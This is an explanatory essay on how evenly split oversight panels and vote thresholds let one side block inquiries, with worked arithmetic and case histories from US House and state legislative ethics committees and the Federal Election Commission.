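# Evenly split review panels and the votes needed to open an inquiry

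## How an even split or a majority rule stops an inquiry

An institution appoints a review panel to investigate suspected wrongdoing or failure, often by its own people. Legislatures use review panels for complaints about their members, and election regulators use them for complaints about campaigns. An incident panel does the same kind of work for AI incidents, establishing what happened and why, whether a company, several parties or a government runs the panel.

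Many panels must vote to start an inquiry before they can act on a complaint. This is the opening vote, and the number of votes needed is the opening threshold. Two common designs let a side use this vote to protect its own people. On an evenly split panel, two rival sides hold the same number of seats, so neither can reach a majority without help from the other. On a panel with unequal sides, a majority rule leaves the decision to the larger side. Under either design, a side with enough seats can block an inquiry by withholding its votes, without having to defend anyone or dispute any evidence.

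Evenly split panels are an established design in American government. The US House ethics committee has five members from each party. The Senate's ethics committee has three from each, under the *Rules of the Select Committee on Ethics* in the Congressional Record. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law, has six seats and needs four votes to open a case.

### The stages of a case

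A case before such a panel usually goes through a complaint, a preliminary review, an opening vote, an investigation, a finding and publication. The House committee's current rules, printed in the House Committee on Rules' *Rules Adopted by the Committees of the House of Representatives* (2025), cover the early stages. A complainant submits the complaint in writing and under oath. A complainant from outside the House also needs a member to certify that the complaint is in good faith and deserves review. The committee's chair and its ranking minority member, who leads the other party's members on the committee, then have up to 14 days to check whether the complaint meets the formal requirements. They can gather more information before recommending what to do with the complaint, but only jointly, so either can block this step. The committee then votes on whether to create an investigative subcommittee,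 which requires a majority of all members, or six of the ten.

The House Committee on Ethics' *Rules of the Committee on Ethics* (2017), an older edition, describes the later stages. The investigative subcommittee has four members, two from each party. It takes sworn testimony and can subpoena documents. If it finds "substantial reason to believe" that a violation occurred, it may adopt a formal charge. Committee members who did not serve on that subcommittee then hold a hearing and decide whether clear and convincing evidence proves the charge. The full committee votes on any report to the House.

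A side can withhold votes at several points, including the vote to open an inquiry. Under the 2017 rules, the subcommittee could widen its inquiry only with a majority of its own members and a majority of the full committee. Gatekeeping is the use of control over opening, scope or access to keep investigators away from a matter. It can happen at any of these points but is hardest to see at the opening vote.

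An opened case leaves a public record that readers can follow, and if the case stalls, they can ask why. The House Committee on Ethics' *Statement of the Chairman and Ranking Member of the Committee on Ethics* on Representative Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick announced a unanimous vote to renew an inquiry for the 2025–26 Congress and named the four members who would run it. A later statement with the same title reported that the subcommittee had transmitted its charge on January 21, 2026, and announced a second subcommittee to judge the charge. A refusal to open an inquiry produces no testimony, collected documents or draft report. If the panel meets in private, as the House committee normally does, the public may never learn that it voted.

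An outsider can infer little from the committee's own figures, which do not count blocked cases. The committee worked on 41 matters in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *Summary of Activities 118th Congress* (2025). It addressed 20 of them publicly, resolved 12 confidentially and left nine pending, and it created three investigative subcommittees. The chair and ranking minority member can authorize staff to interview witnesses and request documents without a subcommittee, and most of the committee's investigations run that way, so the committee may have gathered facts in a case that never had one. All 12 confidential resolutions may have been correct, but nobody outside the committee can check.

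The voting rule does not make this secrecy inevitable. The ethics committee of the Minnesota House of Representatives also has equal numbers from each party, but complaints there have been public from filing since 1996 (McCormack, 2023, *Ethical Issues and the Minnesota House*). The US House has a partial remedy, in which an outside board screens some allegations and refers them to the committee with a report. If the committee ties on such a referral or misses its deadlines, it must publish the board's report, and the chair must explain publicly where the matter stands. If the committee votes to dismiss and the board had not recommended going further, the report can stay private.

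### How many members it takes to block

The blocking group is the smallest number of members who can stop an inquiry from opening by withholding their votes. Its size depends on *n*, the number of members able to vote, and *q*, the number of votes needed to open an inquiry.

Suppose that *b* members withhold their votes. The others can supply at most *n* − *b* votes in favor. The motion must fail once *n* − *b* is smaller than *q*, which happens as soon as *b* is larger than *n* − *q*. The smallest whole number that meets this condition is

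blocking group = *n* − *q* + 1.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups can control the result of a vote, gives the same formula for a more general case, in which voters choose which of several objects to accept and each object has its own quota, *q*. Forcing an object in takes at least *q* of the *n* voters, and forcing it out takes at least *n* − *q* + 1.

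| Members able to vote (*n*) | Votes needed to open (*q*) | Blocking group | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 | Either side of a 3–3 panel |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | Either side of a 5–5 panel |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | The side with three seats; the side with two cannot |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Either side of a 2–2 panel |

The last row fits the Minnesota committee, which has had four members for many years. A complaint needs a majority of the whole committee to go on to a full hearing, so two members can end a case.

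In every row, the blocking group is as large as the side that uses it, so a side can veto an inquiry only if all its members stay together. On a 3–3 panel that needs four votes, one member who crosses over is enough to open an inquiry if the other side is united in favor. With a higher threshold, a side can block an inquiry despite a dissenter. If the same panel needed five votes, two members could block. A vacancy or a recusal (a member's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict of interest) has a similar effect when the threshold stays fixed, because it lowers *n*.

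### Ties, abstentions and empty chairs

Under ordinary rules, a 3–3 vote on opening an inquiry is a refusal, even though half the panel wanted to go ahead. No inquiry exists before the vote, and a motion that fails leaves things as they were. The members who want to investigate therefore need a majority, while their opponents can block the inquiry without one.

When a panel ties or does not decide in time, the rules prescribe a default outcome, and for most motions the default is that nothing happens. Minnesota's written rules require the committee to dismiss a complaint unless a majority of all its members finds probable cause. A 2–2 split therefore ends a case, just as a 4–0 vote against it would. Ties can also hurt the accused. McCormack reports that in 2003 the committee tied on a request from an accused member's lawyer to subpoena the complainants, and the lawyer did not get the subpoenas.

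How the rules treat members who abstain or stay away matters almost as much. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) distinguishes "simple" rules, which count only the members present and voting, from "absolute" rules, which require a fixed share of the entire membership. In a body of 12, a 6–6 vote defeats a motion under both kinds of majority rule, assuming ties favor the status quo. If one opponent abstains, the motion passes 6–5 under a simple majority rule. It still fails under an absolute majority rule, which requires seven votes, so the abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

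The House committee needs a fixed number of votes to open an inquiry, however many members attend, so five members can block one by voting no, abstaining or staying away. If the five stay away, the meeting cannot go ahead, because the chair cannot accept a motion to open unless six members are present.

Vermeule calls the result "strategic ambiguity". A member who did not vote can plead other business or a wish to reserve judgment, and nobody can prove otherwise. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's objection that an absent legislator betrays his duty and keeps his reputation. Vermeule replies that this cover can be useful when the pressure on a member comes from a narrow interest group, because it frees the member to act for the general good. That reply is weak for votes on opening an inquiry, because being absent can help to block a case against a colleague but not to open one. A member who wants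 to open a case has to vote yes in front of the colleagues most likely to resent it.

### Two different vetoes

Evenly split panels and majority rules on uneven panels can both stop an inquiry, but they distribute the power to do so differently. The game-theory concept of a blocking coalition helps show the difference. *The topology of simple games* (2025) defines it as a group that cannot win a vote by itself but whose opponents cannot win without it. In the paper's example, four players form two pairs, and a motion passes only with support from at least one member of each pair. Each pair can therefore block the other but cannot pass a motion alone.

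On a 3–3 panel that needs four votes to open an inquiry, each side can block inquiries into its own people, because the other side needs at least one vote from them. The likely failure is too few inquiries into both sides.

On a 3–2 panel that needs three votes to open an inquiry, the larger side can open or block any inquiry, while the smaller side can do neither. The danger is selective investigation, in which the larger side investigates its rivals but not itself. Such a panel might still open many inquiries, so one would have to check whose conduct they concern to detect the problem.

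The distinction matters when designing a panel because an obvious fix for one problem causes the other. Giving one side of a 3–3 panel a fourth seat ends the ties, but if opening an inquiry takes four of the seven votes, that side can then open or block any inquiry on its own.

### The case for both designs

Some of the reasons for adopting these rules are good. A party that controls a panel outright can open inquiries into its critics, time them for maximum damage and drop them once they have served their purpose. An even split prevents this. Rule-makers seem to take the danger seriously. The House committee must return any complaint that arrives within 60 days before an election in which its subject is a candidate, and Minnesota's must issue a public letter of reproval to anyone whose complaint a majority of its members finds frivolous.

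The other argument is that an even split gives findings more authority, because the accused cannot easily dismiss a finding as an attack by opponents when members of their own side voted for it. The House Committee on Ethics defends its structure on roughly this ground. It says that ethics rules should apply without regard to partisan concerns, and that equal numbers mean it "can only take action with bipartisan consensus." It adds that private meetings let members talk frankly enough to build that consensus. The argument has force when members bargain in good faith, but not when one side has decided in advance not to agree.

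A majority rule on an uneven panel does not protect the smaller side from the larger, but it has more modest merits. When everyone votes, an odd-numbered panel always reaches a decision. Requiring a majority of the full membership also prevents a few members from committing the whole panel at a poorly attended meeting. On a ten-member panel with a quorum of six, a simple majority rule would let four people open an inquiry, while an absolute majority rule would still require six. Vermeule (2007), in *Absolute Majority Rules*, describes this as insurance for majorities against strategic behavior by minorities. Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, examines the opposite approach, in which rules deliberately give a minority the power to initiate action.

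### Why opening is different from finding

Most of these arguments are about judgment and punishment. Nobody should lose a position or a reputation because rivals outvoted their friends, and a verdict that half the institution rejects will not settle much. But a vote to open an inquiry decides only whether anyone will find out what happened, and a mistake there has different consequences.

Opening an inquiry in error is expensive because investigations take so much work. Across all its matters in 2023 and 2024, the House committee conducted 101 voluntary interviews, authorized 108 subpoenas and reviewed more than 1.4 million pages of documents. The person under investigation also faces legal fees and public suspicion. The committee's statement on the renewed inquiry cautioned that an investigation does not itself indicate a violation, but many readers will infer one anyway. The inquiry can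 still correct the mistake that started it, because if the allegation was false, the evidence should show that, and the panel can close the case and give its reasons.

A wrong refusal has no such built-in correction, because nobody collected the evidence that would expose the error. Prosecutors or journalists may find that evidence later, or a thorough preliminary review may already have found some of it. Otherwise, members on both sides of the vote have only the same thin file, and neither side can show that it was right. Delay makes this worse because the House committee loses jurisdiction when the person it is investigating leaves the House, and it generally cannot investigate conduct from before the third previous Congress.

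Some rules reflect part of this difference by requiring stronger evidence at later stages. Minnesota's committee can send a complaint to a hearing if the allegations are more probably true than not, but it needs clear and convincing evidence to recommend discipline. The US House committee also requires stronger evidence for a finding than for a charge. The number of votes required, however, stays the same. Minnesota's committee needs a majority of all its members at both points. The House committee needs six of its ten members to create an investigative subcommittee and six to send a letter of reproval, so the five members who could block a punishment can also block the investigation.

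## Where it has failed: legislative ethics committees with equal party numbers

When the US House set up its first ethics committee in 1966, it gave each party six of the 12 seats. The committee's size and name have changed several times since then (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee on Ethics*, 2025), but the parties still hold equal numbers of seats. House Rule XI forbids the committee to "undertake an investigation" of a member's conduct "unless approved by an affirmative vote of a majority of its members."

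The rule makes some exceptions for complaints. The chair and the ranking minority member can jointly appoint an investigative subcommittee without a committee vote once they have a valid complaint. They must appoint one if they have not disposed of the complaint by the end of the review period. Either leader can prevent this automatic start by putting the question on the committee's agenda, after which only a majority vote can open the inquiry.

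### The Gingrich deadlock and the truce

In the spring of 1995, the House ethics committee had five complaints against Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker. They alleged, among other things, that he had used tax-deductible donations to pay for a college course he taught and had let a political consultant use his offices. Another concerned his $4.5 million book contract with a publisher whose owner had financial interests in pending legislation. The committee's five Democrats wanted an outside counsel to investigate, as the committee had arranged in other politically sensitive cases. Its five Republicans wanted to drop the charges. Neither side had the six votes it needed, and the complaints remained unresolved after months of closed meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Committee Deadlocked Over Gingrich Issues*.

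The tie kept the committee from opening an inquiry and also held up routine advice. Gingrich had given up the advance and asked the committee to rule on the rest of his book contract. The committee issued no ruling, and his office announced that he would sign without one and begin a 35-city book tour in August.

Stanley Brand, a former House counsel who had represented members of both parties in ethics cases, told the newspaper that he could not remember such a standoff. Earlier votes had gone 8–2 or 6–4. The parties had equal numbers in those years too, so the even split cannot by itself explain why members stopped voting with the other party. A likelier cause is that the five Republicans were judging their own party's House leader. Democrats talked of bypassing the committee and asking the Justice Department for a special prosecutor.

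The tie delayed an inquiry but did not prevent it. The House Ethics Reform Task Force's *Report of the Ethics Reform Task Force on H. Res. 168* (1997) records that the committee had a special counsel, James M. Cole, before that Congress ended.

The House then rewrote the process. On February 12, 1997, it created the task force, with equal numbers from each party, and halted the filing of new ethics complaints for 65 days. It extended the moratorium several times while the task force finished its work. Congressional observers commonly describe the years that followed as an informal truce, in which members of each party held back from filing complaints against the other. Because the truce was never a rule, it is hard to date precisely, and nobody can count the complaints it discouraged. Both the moratorium and the truce kept complaints from reaching the committee, where they could have led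 to tied votes. The complaints withheld under the truce are even harder to trace than failed votes.

The task force also recommended that the committee notify an accused member in writing when a vote to open an inquiry failed, and that it release its roll-call votes only if a majority of the full committee agreed. The accused would therefore learn of any tie, but either party could keep it from the public by declining to vote for release.

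### The DeLay complaint and the 45-day rule

One aim of the 1997 rewrite was to stop complaints from lingering, and the automatic start served that aim. Its first serious test came in June 2004, when Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat who had already lost his primary, filed a complaint against Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader. Bell alleged that DeLay had illegally funneled corporate money into Texas legislative races, traded legislative favors for donations from an energy company, and misused his office in a fight over the state's electoral districts. DeLay denied all three allegations.

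Joel Hefley, the committee's Republican chair, and Alan Mollohan, its ranking Democrat, studied the complaint for nearly three months. If they had let the deadline pass, an inquiry would have begun automatically. Days before the deadline, one of them put the complaint on the committee's agenda, which meant an inquiry needed six votes, at least one of them Republican. Roll Call's *DeLay Probe Faces Deadlock* reported that nobody had used this provision in the seven years since the rewrite, and that the task force had expected members to treat it as an "option of last resort." The newspaper did not identify which leader had used it, and noted that the two might still agree on a recommendation.

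Melanie Sloan, whose watchdog group had helped Bell draft the complaint, feared a 5–5 vote. A tie would leave the complaint unresolved until the Congress ended. The next committee would then have to vote on whether to carry it over, and could tie again.

The committee did act against DeLay, however. The Washington Times (2006) later reported that it had voted to punish him for his conduct. The even split did not protect him, because at least one Republican must have joined the five Democrats. Republican leaders then removed the committee's chair and two of its other Republicans. Their replacements could see that they might also be removed if they voted against a member of their own party.

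On January 4, 2005, the first day of the new Congress, the House changed the ethics committee's rules so that a complaint would be dismissed unless a majority voted to pursue it within 45 days. Under the previous rules, a complaint led to an inquiry if the committee did not act on it.

| Rules in force | If the deadline passes without a decision | What it takes to prevent an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
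| 1997 to January 4, 2005 | An inquiry starts | One leader puts the question on the agenda, and five members withhold their votes |
| January 4 to April 27, 2005 | The complaint fails | Five members withhold their votes |
| After April 27, 2005 | An inquiry starts | One leader puts the question on the agenda, and five members withhold their votes |

Five members could block an inquiry under both versions of the rule. To block one, the older rule also required one of two named people to act, followed by a vote. Under the January rule, a party could end a complaint against its own leader by letting 45 days pass, without any member casting a vote that an opponent could later quote.

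DeLay said that the Speaker, Dennis Hastert, had made the changes to stop abuse of the ethics process. If inaction starts an inquiry, it is reasonable to worry that members who want to damage a rival could refuse to settle a weak complaint and wait for the deadline. The older rule already dealt with this, because the chair could force a vote at any time before the deadline and his party's five members could defeat the motion.

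Mollohan and the other four Democrats stopped all the committee's work by refusing to let it organize under the new rules. They used the same blocking power that the new rule had made easier to use against complaints. Mollohan objected equally to the content of the rules and to the way Republican leaders had pushed them through without consulting Democrats or even the committee's own Republicans. Roll Call's *Ethics Logjam Rolls On* reported that his proposal for a bipartisan task force to study the rules failed on a party-line tie. Doc Hastings, the new Republican chair, offered to extend the review period to 90 days and proposed a "gentleman's agreement" that no complaint would fail without a vote. The agreement would have put members on record again, but a tie would still have ended a complaint. Mollohan rejected both offers and said he would not negotiate until the House repealed the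 January changes.

DeLay, by then facing criticism over his overseas travel and his ties to the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, said he wanted to clear his name before the committee. The committee could not hear him because it had not organized. On April 27, less than four months after adopting the new rules, the House restored the old ones.

This is the closest any ethics committee has come to an experiment on defaults. The consequence of inaction changed and then changed back, while the number of seats and the number of votes needed to open an inquiry stayed the same. Experienced politicians seem to have thought the default mattered a great deal, since one party closed down the committee over it and the other eventually gave way.

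The episode is much weaker evidence of what the default does to actual cases. The committee never organized while the 45-day rule was in force, so nobody knows how many complaints would have lapsed under it. The House had changed other things at the same time, including the procedures for respondents and witnesses. The committee had also lost its chair and two other Republicans, and the parties were quarreling over control of its staff. Any of these could have contributed to the stalemate. The older default had faced only one contested complaint, and in that case one of the leaders had stopped the default from applying.

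After the old rule was restored, the committee still took no action for more than a year, even though corruption scandals had reached members of both parties.

### A ranking member under suspicion

Mollohan stepped down as ranking member in April 2006, after accusations that he had directed $178 million to nonprofit groups in his district whose leaders had donated to his campaigns. He denied wrongdoing. Howard Berman, a California Democrat, replaced him, and the following month the committee opened inquiries into a Republican, Bob Ney, and a Democrat, William Jefferson. It also agreed to examine whether a bribery scandal around Randy Cunningham, a former Republican member, involved others. It said it would have investigated DeLay if he had not announced his retirement.

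A spokesman for Hastert suggested that Mollohan had stalled the committee because he was under scrutiny himself, and that Mollohan's replacement had no trouble working with Republicans. Steny Hoyer, then the second-ranking House Democrat, replied that Republicans had fired the chair and two members, purged the professional staff and tried on their own to weaken the rules.

The timing fits the Republican account but does not prove it. The evidence had also grown by then, making inquiries harder for either party to resist. Ney's former chief aide had admitted to conspiring to corrupt him, and two people had pleaded guilty to bribing Jefferson or helping to do so. The Republican account also leaves out the first months of the stalemate, whose public cause was the January rules.

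Even if the charge against Mollohan was wrong, it exposed a gap in the committee's rules. Members were barred from taking part in cases about their own conduct, but that would not have stopped a ranking member who feared an inquiry from slowing down everyone else's cases. The blockage was at the opening stage and affected the committee's whole caseload.

The House responded by making some cases harder to ignore. In June 2007, after a grand jury indicted a member, the House directed the committee to set up an investigative subcommittee within 30 days whenever a member faced criminal charges. This kind of rule is a mandatory trigger, because a stated fact starts an inquiry without a vote. The present version is weaker, because the committee can instead report to the House on why it did not set up a subcommittee. A report on a member's conduct also needs a majority, so an evenly split committee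 that tied on the subcommittee could tie again on the explanation. In 2008 the House created the office whose outside board screens allegations.

### Santos, Gaetz and the decision to publish

In 2023 the committee showed no visible party split in the case of George Santos, a New York Republican accused of fraud involving his campaign finances and his disclosures to the House. It kept investigating alongside a Justice Department criminal inquiry and voted unanimously to send its findings to the full House. Its report did not recommend a punishment. Michael Guest, the committee's Republican chair, then moved on his own initiative to expel Santos, and the House did so by 311 votes to 114.

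A year later, on November 20, 2024, the same committee tied along party lines on whether to release its report on Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, according to Michigan Public's *House Ethics Committee is deadlocked on whether to release Gaetz report* (2024). The committee had restarted its inquiry into him early in 2023, and in June 2024 Guest and Susan Wild, the ranking Democrat, publicly described the allegations, which included sexual misconduct and illicit drug use. Gaetz denied wrongdoing. He resigned from the House after Donald Trump chose him for attorney general, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, publicly urged the committee not to release the report.

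By then the committee had opened the inquiry and gathered the evidence, so the tie blocked only publication. Johnson argued that the committee did not release findings about people who had left the House. Kedric Payne, a former House ethics attorney, said that it could but typically did not. The Republicans who opposed release therefore had both a precedent to cite and a party interest, and because the vote was closed, outsiders cannot tell which motivated them.

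The public nearly didn't learn of the tie. Kane reports in *Gaetz investigation divides Ethics Committee, shining light on report* that Guest left the meeting and said there had been no agreement to release the report. Wild, who had at first refused to comment, returned to the cameras to say that Guest had wrongly implied an agreement to keep it secret and that the committee had deadlocked. Guest's statement was accurate, but it suggested that the committee had reached a decision when it had split 5–5.

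Gaetz withdrew from consideration the next day, and the committee later voted to release the report. The tie had blocked its release on a day when Gaetz was meeting the senators who would vote on his nomination, several of whom were asking to see the findings. Delaying a report by a few weeks can keep it from informing a decision made in the meantime.

### The House committee in 2025 and 2026

The committee has since opened inquiries into members of both parties at a fast pace. In November 2025 it set up a subcommittee to investigate Cory Mills, a Florida Republican. The subcommittee had issued more than 20 subpoenas by May 2026, according to the Magnolia Tribune. The House also voted 310–103 to send the committee a resolution to censure Mills, a vote that Good Morning America described as crossing party lines. In March 2026 the committee opened a formal inquiry into Tony Gonzales, a Texas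 Republican accused of a sexual relationship with one of his staff.

Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick's case went further than most. The House Committee on Ethics announced that, after a public hearing on March 26, 2026, a subcommittee had found 25 counts against the Florida Democrat proven. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she resigned in April, just as the committee was about to recommend a punishment. Gonzales and Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat also accused of sexual misconduct, resigned the same month, before the committee finished its work on their cases.

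By August, the Washington Examiner's *Meet the 10 members with ongoing ethics investigations* listed ten open cases. The House Ethics Committee may have voted to open fewer than ten, because it also counts fact-gathering without a subcommittee as an investigation (*Committee Report*, 2025).

On November 23, 2026, the committee published findings against three more members, one Democrat and two Republicans. It found that Jimmy Gomez of California had made unwelcome sexual advances to a House staffer, that Troy Nehls of Texas had broken campaign-finance law and that Mike Collins of Georgia had failed to supervise an office that misspent public money. It also recommended that the House hold Collins's former chief of staff in contempt for defying a subpoena. The committee did not recommend specific sanctions against any of the three (Santaliz, 2026, *House Ethics finds misconduct by three outgoing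 lawmakers*). In Gomez's case, it said too little time remained before he left.

The Gomez inquiry shows what a committee can miss if it refuses to open an inquiry. It began with a report that someone had seen him kissing a staffer in public. Gomez told the committee about a consensual encounter. When the committee contacted the woman, she gave a very different account, according to WSOC-TV's *Democratic Rep. Jimmy Gomez resigns after Ethics panel finds evidence*, and the committee found her credible. Gomez disputes the findings and says the committee left out important parts of his testimony. If the committee had decided on the original report alone, it would have had little reason to suspect anything worse than a consensual relationship.

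These cases show that an evenly split committee can investigate members of both parties and find against them. They are weaker evidence that the split no longer protects anyone. All three members in the November reports were leaving Congress, so their parties had little to lose. Gingrich and DeLay, by contrast, were party leaders, and Gaetz was a cabinet nominee. The record also omits any failed private votes to open an inquiry.

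In 2026, resignations and timing disrupted the House Ethics Committee's work more visibly than ties did. The committee responded on November 19 by approving several rule changes, which CBS News' *House Ethics Committee aims to speed up sexual misconduct investigations* (2026) describes as an effort to better handle sexual misconduct cases. The package it had announced two days earlier, in its *Statement of the Committee on Ethics* (2026), would end a subcommittee's role once it adopted findings, so that the full committee could take up a case sooner. It would also let the chair and ranking member issue subpoenas jointly, without a vote of the full committee. This is faster when the two leaders agree, but it lets either one block a subpoena, whereas under the old procedure a single member who crossed party lines could have supplied the sixth vote. The announced package would not change the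 number of votes needed to open an inquiry.

Members can also protect one another without a tie. In early March 2026 the full House stopped an attempt by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, to force the release of records on sexual misconduct by members. It referred her resolution to the ethics committee, and only 38 Republicans and 27 Democrats voted against the referral, according to the radio station 600 WREC's *House Kills Resolution To Release Congressional Sexual Misconduct Reports* (2026). Some who voted for the referral may have had good reasons, such as the privacy of victims. But an even split protects each party only from the other, and here large majorities of both parties supported the referral.

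### Ties in Minnesota and Illinois

Smaller panels, including the US Senate's ethics committee, have the same weakness. The Minnesota Senate's ethics committee had two Republicans and two members of the DFL, the state's Democratic party, when it took up a complaint against Geoff Michel in 2012.

Michel had been the Republicans' deputy majority leader. In December 2011 he told reporters he had known for only a few weeks about an affair between the majority leader and a Senate employee, but he later admitted he had known since September. Sandy Pappas, a DFL senator, filed a complaint seeking a public apology. Michel and Pappas both testified under oath at a hearing on March 23, 2012, and the committee split 2–2. The members had agreed to resume that evening, but the Republicans did not appear. The two DFL members waited an hour, and the Republican chair later ended the meeting through a statement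 to the media, according to the Star Tribune's *Senate committee deadlocks on sex-scandal ethics complaint* (2012).

The committee tried again on April 17. The two Republicans voted that the complaint had no merit and needed no further investigation, and the two DFL members voted the opposite way. The committee then deadlocked for several hours over whether to adjourn. The Star Tribune's *Ethics panel at impasse on Michel* (2012) quotes Michel calling the result a "victory," because no majority had found that he did anything wrong. Kathy Sheran, a DFL member of the committee, pointed out that no majority had cleared him either.

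The vote blocked further investigation after a first hearing. Under Minnesota House rules, a tie dismisses the complaint, but here the complaint stayed open, in Sheran's words, "in perpetuity." For Michel, who was not seeking re-election, an open complaint with no further inquiry was close to a dismissal. It would have been a heavier burden for an innocent member who wanted to run again.

Party loyalty may not explain everything about the case. The employee had lost his job and was threatening to sue the Senate, and the chair repeatedly steered members away from questions that might affect the lawsuit. Pappas said this had kept her from getting answers. A panel without a party split might have had the same problem, but it would have had a way to reach a decision.

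In Illinois, the Legislative Ethics Commission, a panel of eight state lawmakers from both parties, tied over a case that an inspector had already investigated. Julie Porter, the legislative inspector general until February 2019, had found what she called "serious wrongdoing" by a sitting legislator. She later told a state task force that the commission had blocked release of her report. *The easy way out needs to end* (Miller, 2020) reproduces a *Chicago Tribune* account of the votes, based on commission records about a finding that someone had broken a state law requiring cooperation with her investigations.

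On May 16, 2019, a Democrat moved to close the case. The vote was 4–4, so the motion failed and the case stayed open. The question came back eight days later because of a procedural problem with the first vote, and this time a Republican moved to find that there was enough evidence of a violation. The vote was again 4–4, and the report stayed secret. On an evenly split panel, the person who words the motion can therefore choose which side needs an extra vote.

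Miller, who writes a newsletter on Illinois politics, thinks each party tolerates the other's blocking because it expects to need the same protection when one of its own members is in trouble. The two votes are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the Republicans did try to move the case forward and the records cover only one matter. To test his view, someone would have to compare how the same commissioners voted when the accused belonged to the other party, and the commission's secrecy makes that difficult. The *Tribune* learned of these two votes only through an open-records request.

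## Where it has failed: the six-member US Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission publishes its votes after it closes an enforcement case, so outsiders can count the ties. Several people have, which makes it the best-documented evenly split panel in the United States.

Unlike members of an ethics committee, who judge each other, commissioners police candidates, parties, companies, unions and advocacy groups. Nobody who holds a federal office or job can be appointed. The conflict of interest comes from party ties, because commissioners vote on complaints against their own party and its rivals. The presidents who nominate them and the senators who confirm them also run in the elections that the Commission polices.

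### Six seats and four votes

Congress redesigned the Commission after a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, *Buckley v. Valeo*. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Election Commission* section, it has six voting members, no more than three from the same party. Other federal commissions typically have five or seven seats, and their statutes try only to prevent a party from holding more than a bare majority, according to *Joining the Party* (2025), a book chapter on political parties and the Constitution. Issue One, a group that wants stronger enforcement, describes the Commission as "designed for deadlock" in its report *Busted & Broke* (2019).

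The cap of three members per party does not guarantee three from each party, since an independent can hold a seat. An independent held one for much of the 2010s and usually voted with the two Democrats on the disputed cases.

Four commissioners must vote yes before the Commission can investigate, issue regulations or advisory opinions, go to court, or report a violation to law enforcement. The number stays at four no matter how many seats are empty.

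The Commission first votes on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law or is about to. The eCFR's *The reason to believe finding; notification*, the Commission's regulation, repeats the four-vote requirement. The standard of proof is low. A yes vote means that a violation may have occurred and that the staff can gather more facts. After the investigation, the Commission votes on whether there is "probable cause," which also takes four votes.

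### One complaint, from filing to dismissal

American Action Network is a tax-exempt advocacy group that spent millions of dollars on political advertising around the 2010 elections. In 2012 Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that American Action Network should have registered as a political committee, which would have required it to report its donors. A group must register if it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections and its major purpose is to elect or defeat candidates.

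The Commission's general counsel, who leads its nonpartisan legal staff, reviews each complaint along with any reply from the accused. In this case the staff calculated that the group had spent more than $17 million on federal campaign activity between 2009 and 2011, about 63% of its total spending, and the counsel recommended an investigation. *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (Ravel, 2017) describes the commissioners' 2014 vote on that recommendation. Ravel was one of the three commissioners who voted to investigate, and the three Republicans, Lee Goodman, Caroline Hunter and Matthew Petersen, voted no.

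After the tie, the Commission voted separately, and unanimously, to dismiss the complaint, according to Moore (2025), in *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC*. The three commissioners who had just voted to investigate helped to close the case. They could have kept it open, because a motion to dismiss also needs four votes under the Commission's internal rules. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that hears most cases about the Commission, has likewise stressed that a failed vote to investigate is not a dismissal. But the law keeps open cases confidential. Dismissing this one made the votes public and gave CREW a decision to challenge in court.

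A similar complaint, against the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, got further. This private advocacy group had told the tax authorities it had no plans to spend money on elections. The FEC commissioners tied on whether it should have registered as a political committee, but voted unanimously to investigate whether it had failed to report its spending. The staff found that it had put at least 85% of its 2010 spending, or $4.77 million, into political advertisements. The counsel again recommended finding that it should have registered, but no commissioner changed their vote in response to the new evidence, and they tied again. They also tied on whether to negotiate a settlement.

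### How often the Commission ties

Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, published her count of deadlocked votes in February 2017, as she was resigning. Her office reviewed the votes in every enforcement case closed between 2006 and 2016. It left out votes to close a file and send letters, and counted any vote with fewer than four in favor as deadlocked, even if the split was not 3–3. Ravel also cites earlier counts by the Congressional Research Service and by Public Citizen, an advocacy group.

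| Who counted | Percentage of what | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravel | Substantive votes in cases closed that year | 2.9% (2006) | 30% (2016) |
| Ravel | Closed cases with at least one deadlocked substantive vote | 4.2% (2006) | 37.5% (2016) |
| Ravel | Closed cases that ended because of a deadlock | 0% (2006) | 12.5% (2016) |
| Congressional Research Service | Closed enforcement cases with a deadlock | 13% (2008–09) | 24.4% (2014) |
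| Public Citizen | Enforcement votes | 0.9% of 1,036 (2003) | 22.5% of 204 (2013) |

None of these counts is an academic study, and Ravel and Public Citizen both wanted tougher enforcement. Still, they all show a large increase.

The percentages differ mainly because they use different denominators, so several different figures can be accurate for the same year. Suppose a commission closes ten cases, with four votes in each. Two of the cases have one tie apiece, and one of those ties ends its case. Then 5% of votes tied, 20% of cases had a tie and 10% of cases ended because of one. If the staff had recommended an investigation in only four of the ten cases, including the two that tied, the commission tied in half of the cases where a tie could block a recommended investigation. Including votes on budgets and personnel would bring the share of tied votes below 5%.

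Percentages can also exaggerate a trend when the total number of votes falls. Public Citizen's percentages work out to about nine ties in 2003 and 46 in 2013, roughly a fivefold increase. The percentage of votes that tied rose more, 25-fold, because the Commission held far fewer votes in 2013.

The voting rule stayed the same throughout this period, so it cannot by itself explain the increase. Moore blames the replacement of all the Republican commissioners in 2008, after which the new members voted as a bloc. His account is partisan, since he worked for Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic commissioner who fought that bloc for years. But NBC News found a similar pattern in votes on whether to investigate. In cases closed since 2015, the Republicans voted together on that question 98% of the time and the other three commissioners 87%.

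Moore also calls the effect of the turnover immediate, which Ravel's figures don't clearly support. Deadlocks averaged 9.6% of substantive votes in cases closed through 2012, then rose to 26.2% in 2013. Part of that delay may reflect how long cases took to close. Another likely contributor is *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed new kinds of political spending. The commissioners never agreed on new disclosure rules for that spending, so they fought over the law one complaint at a time.

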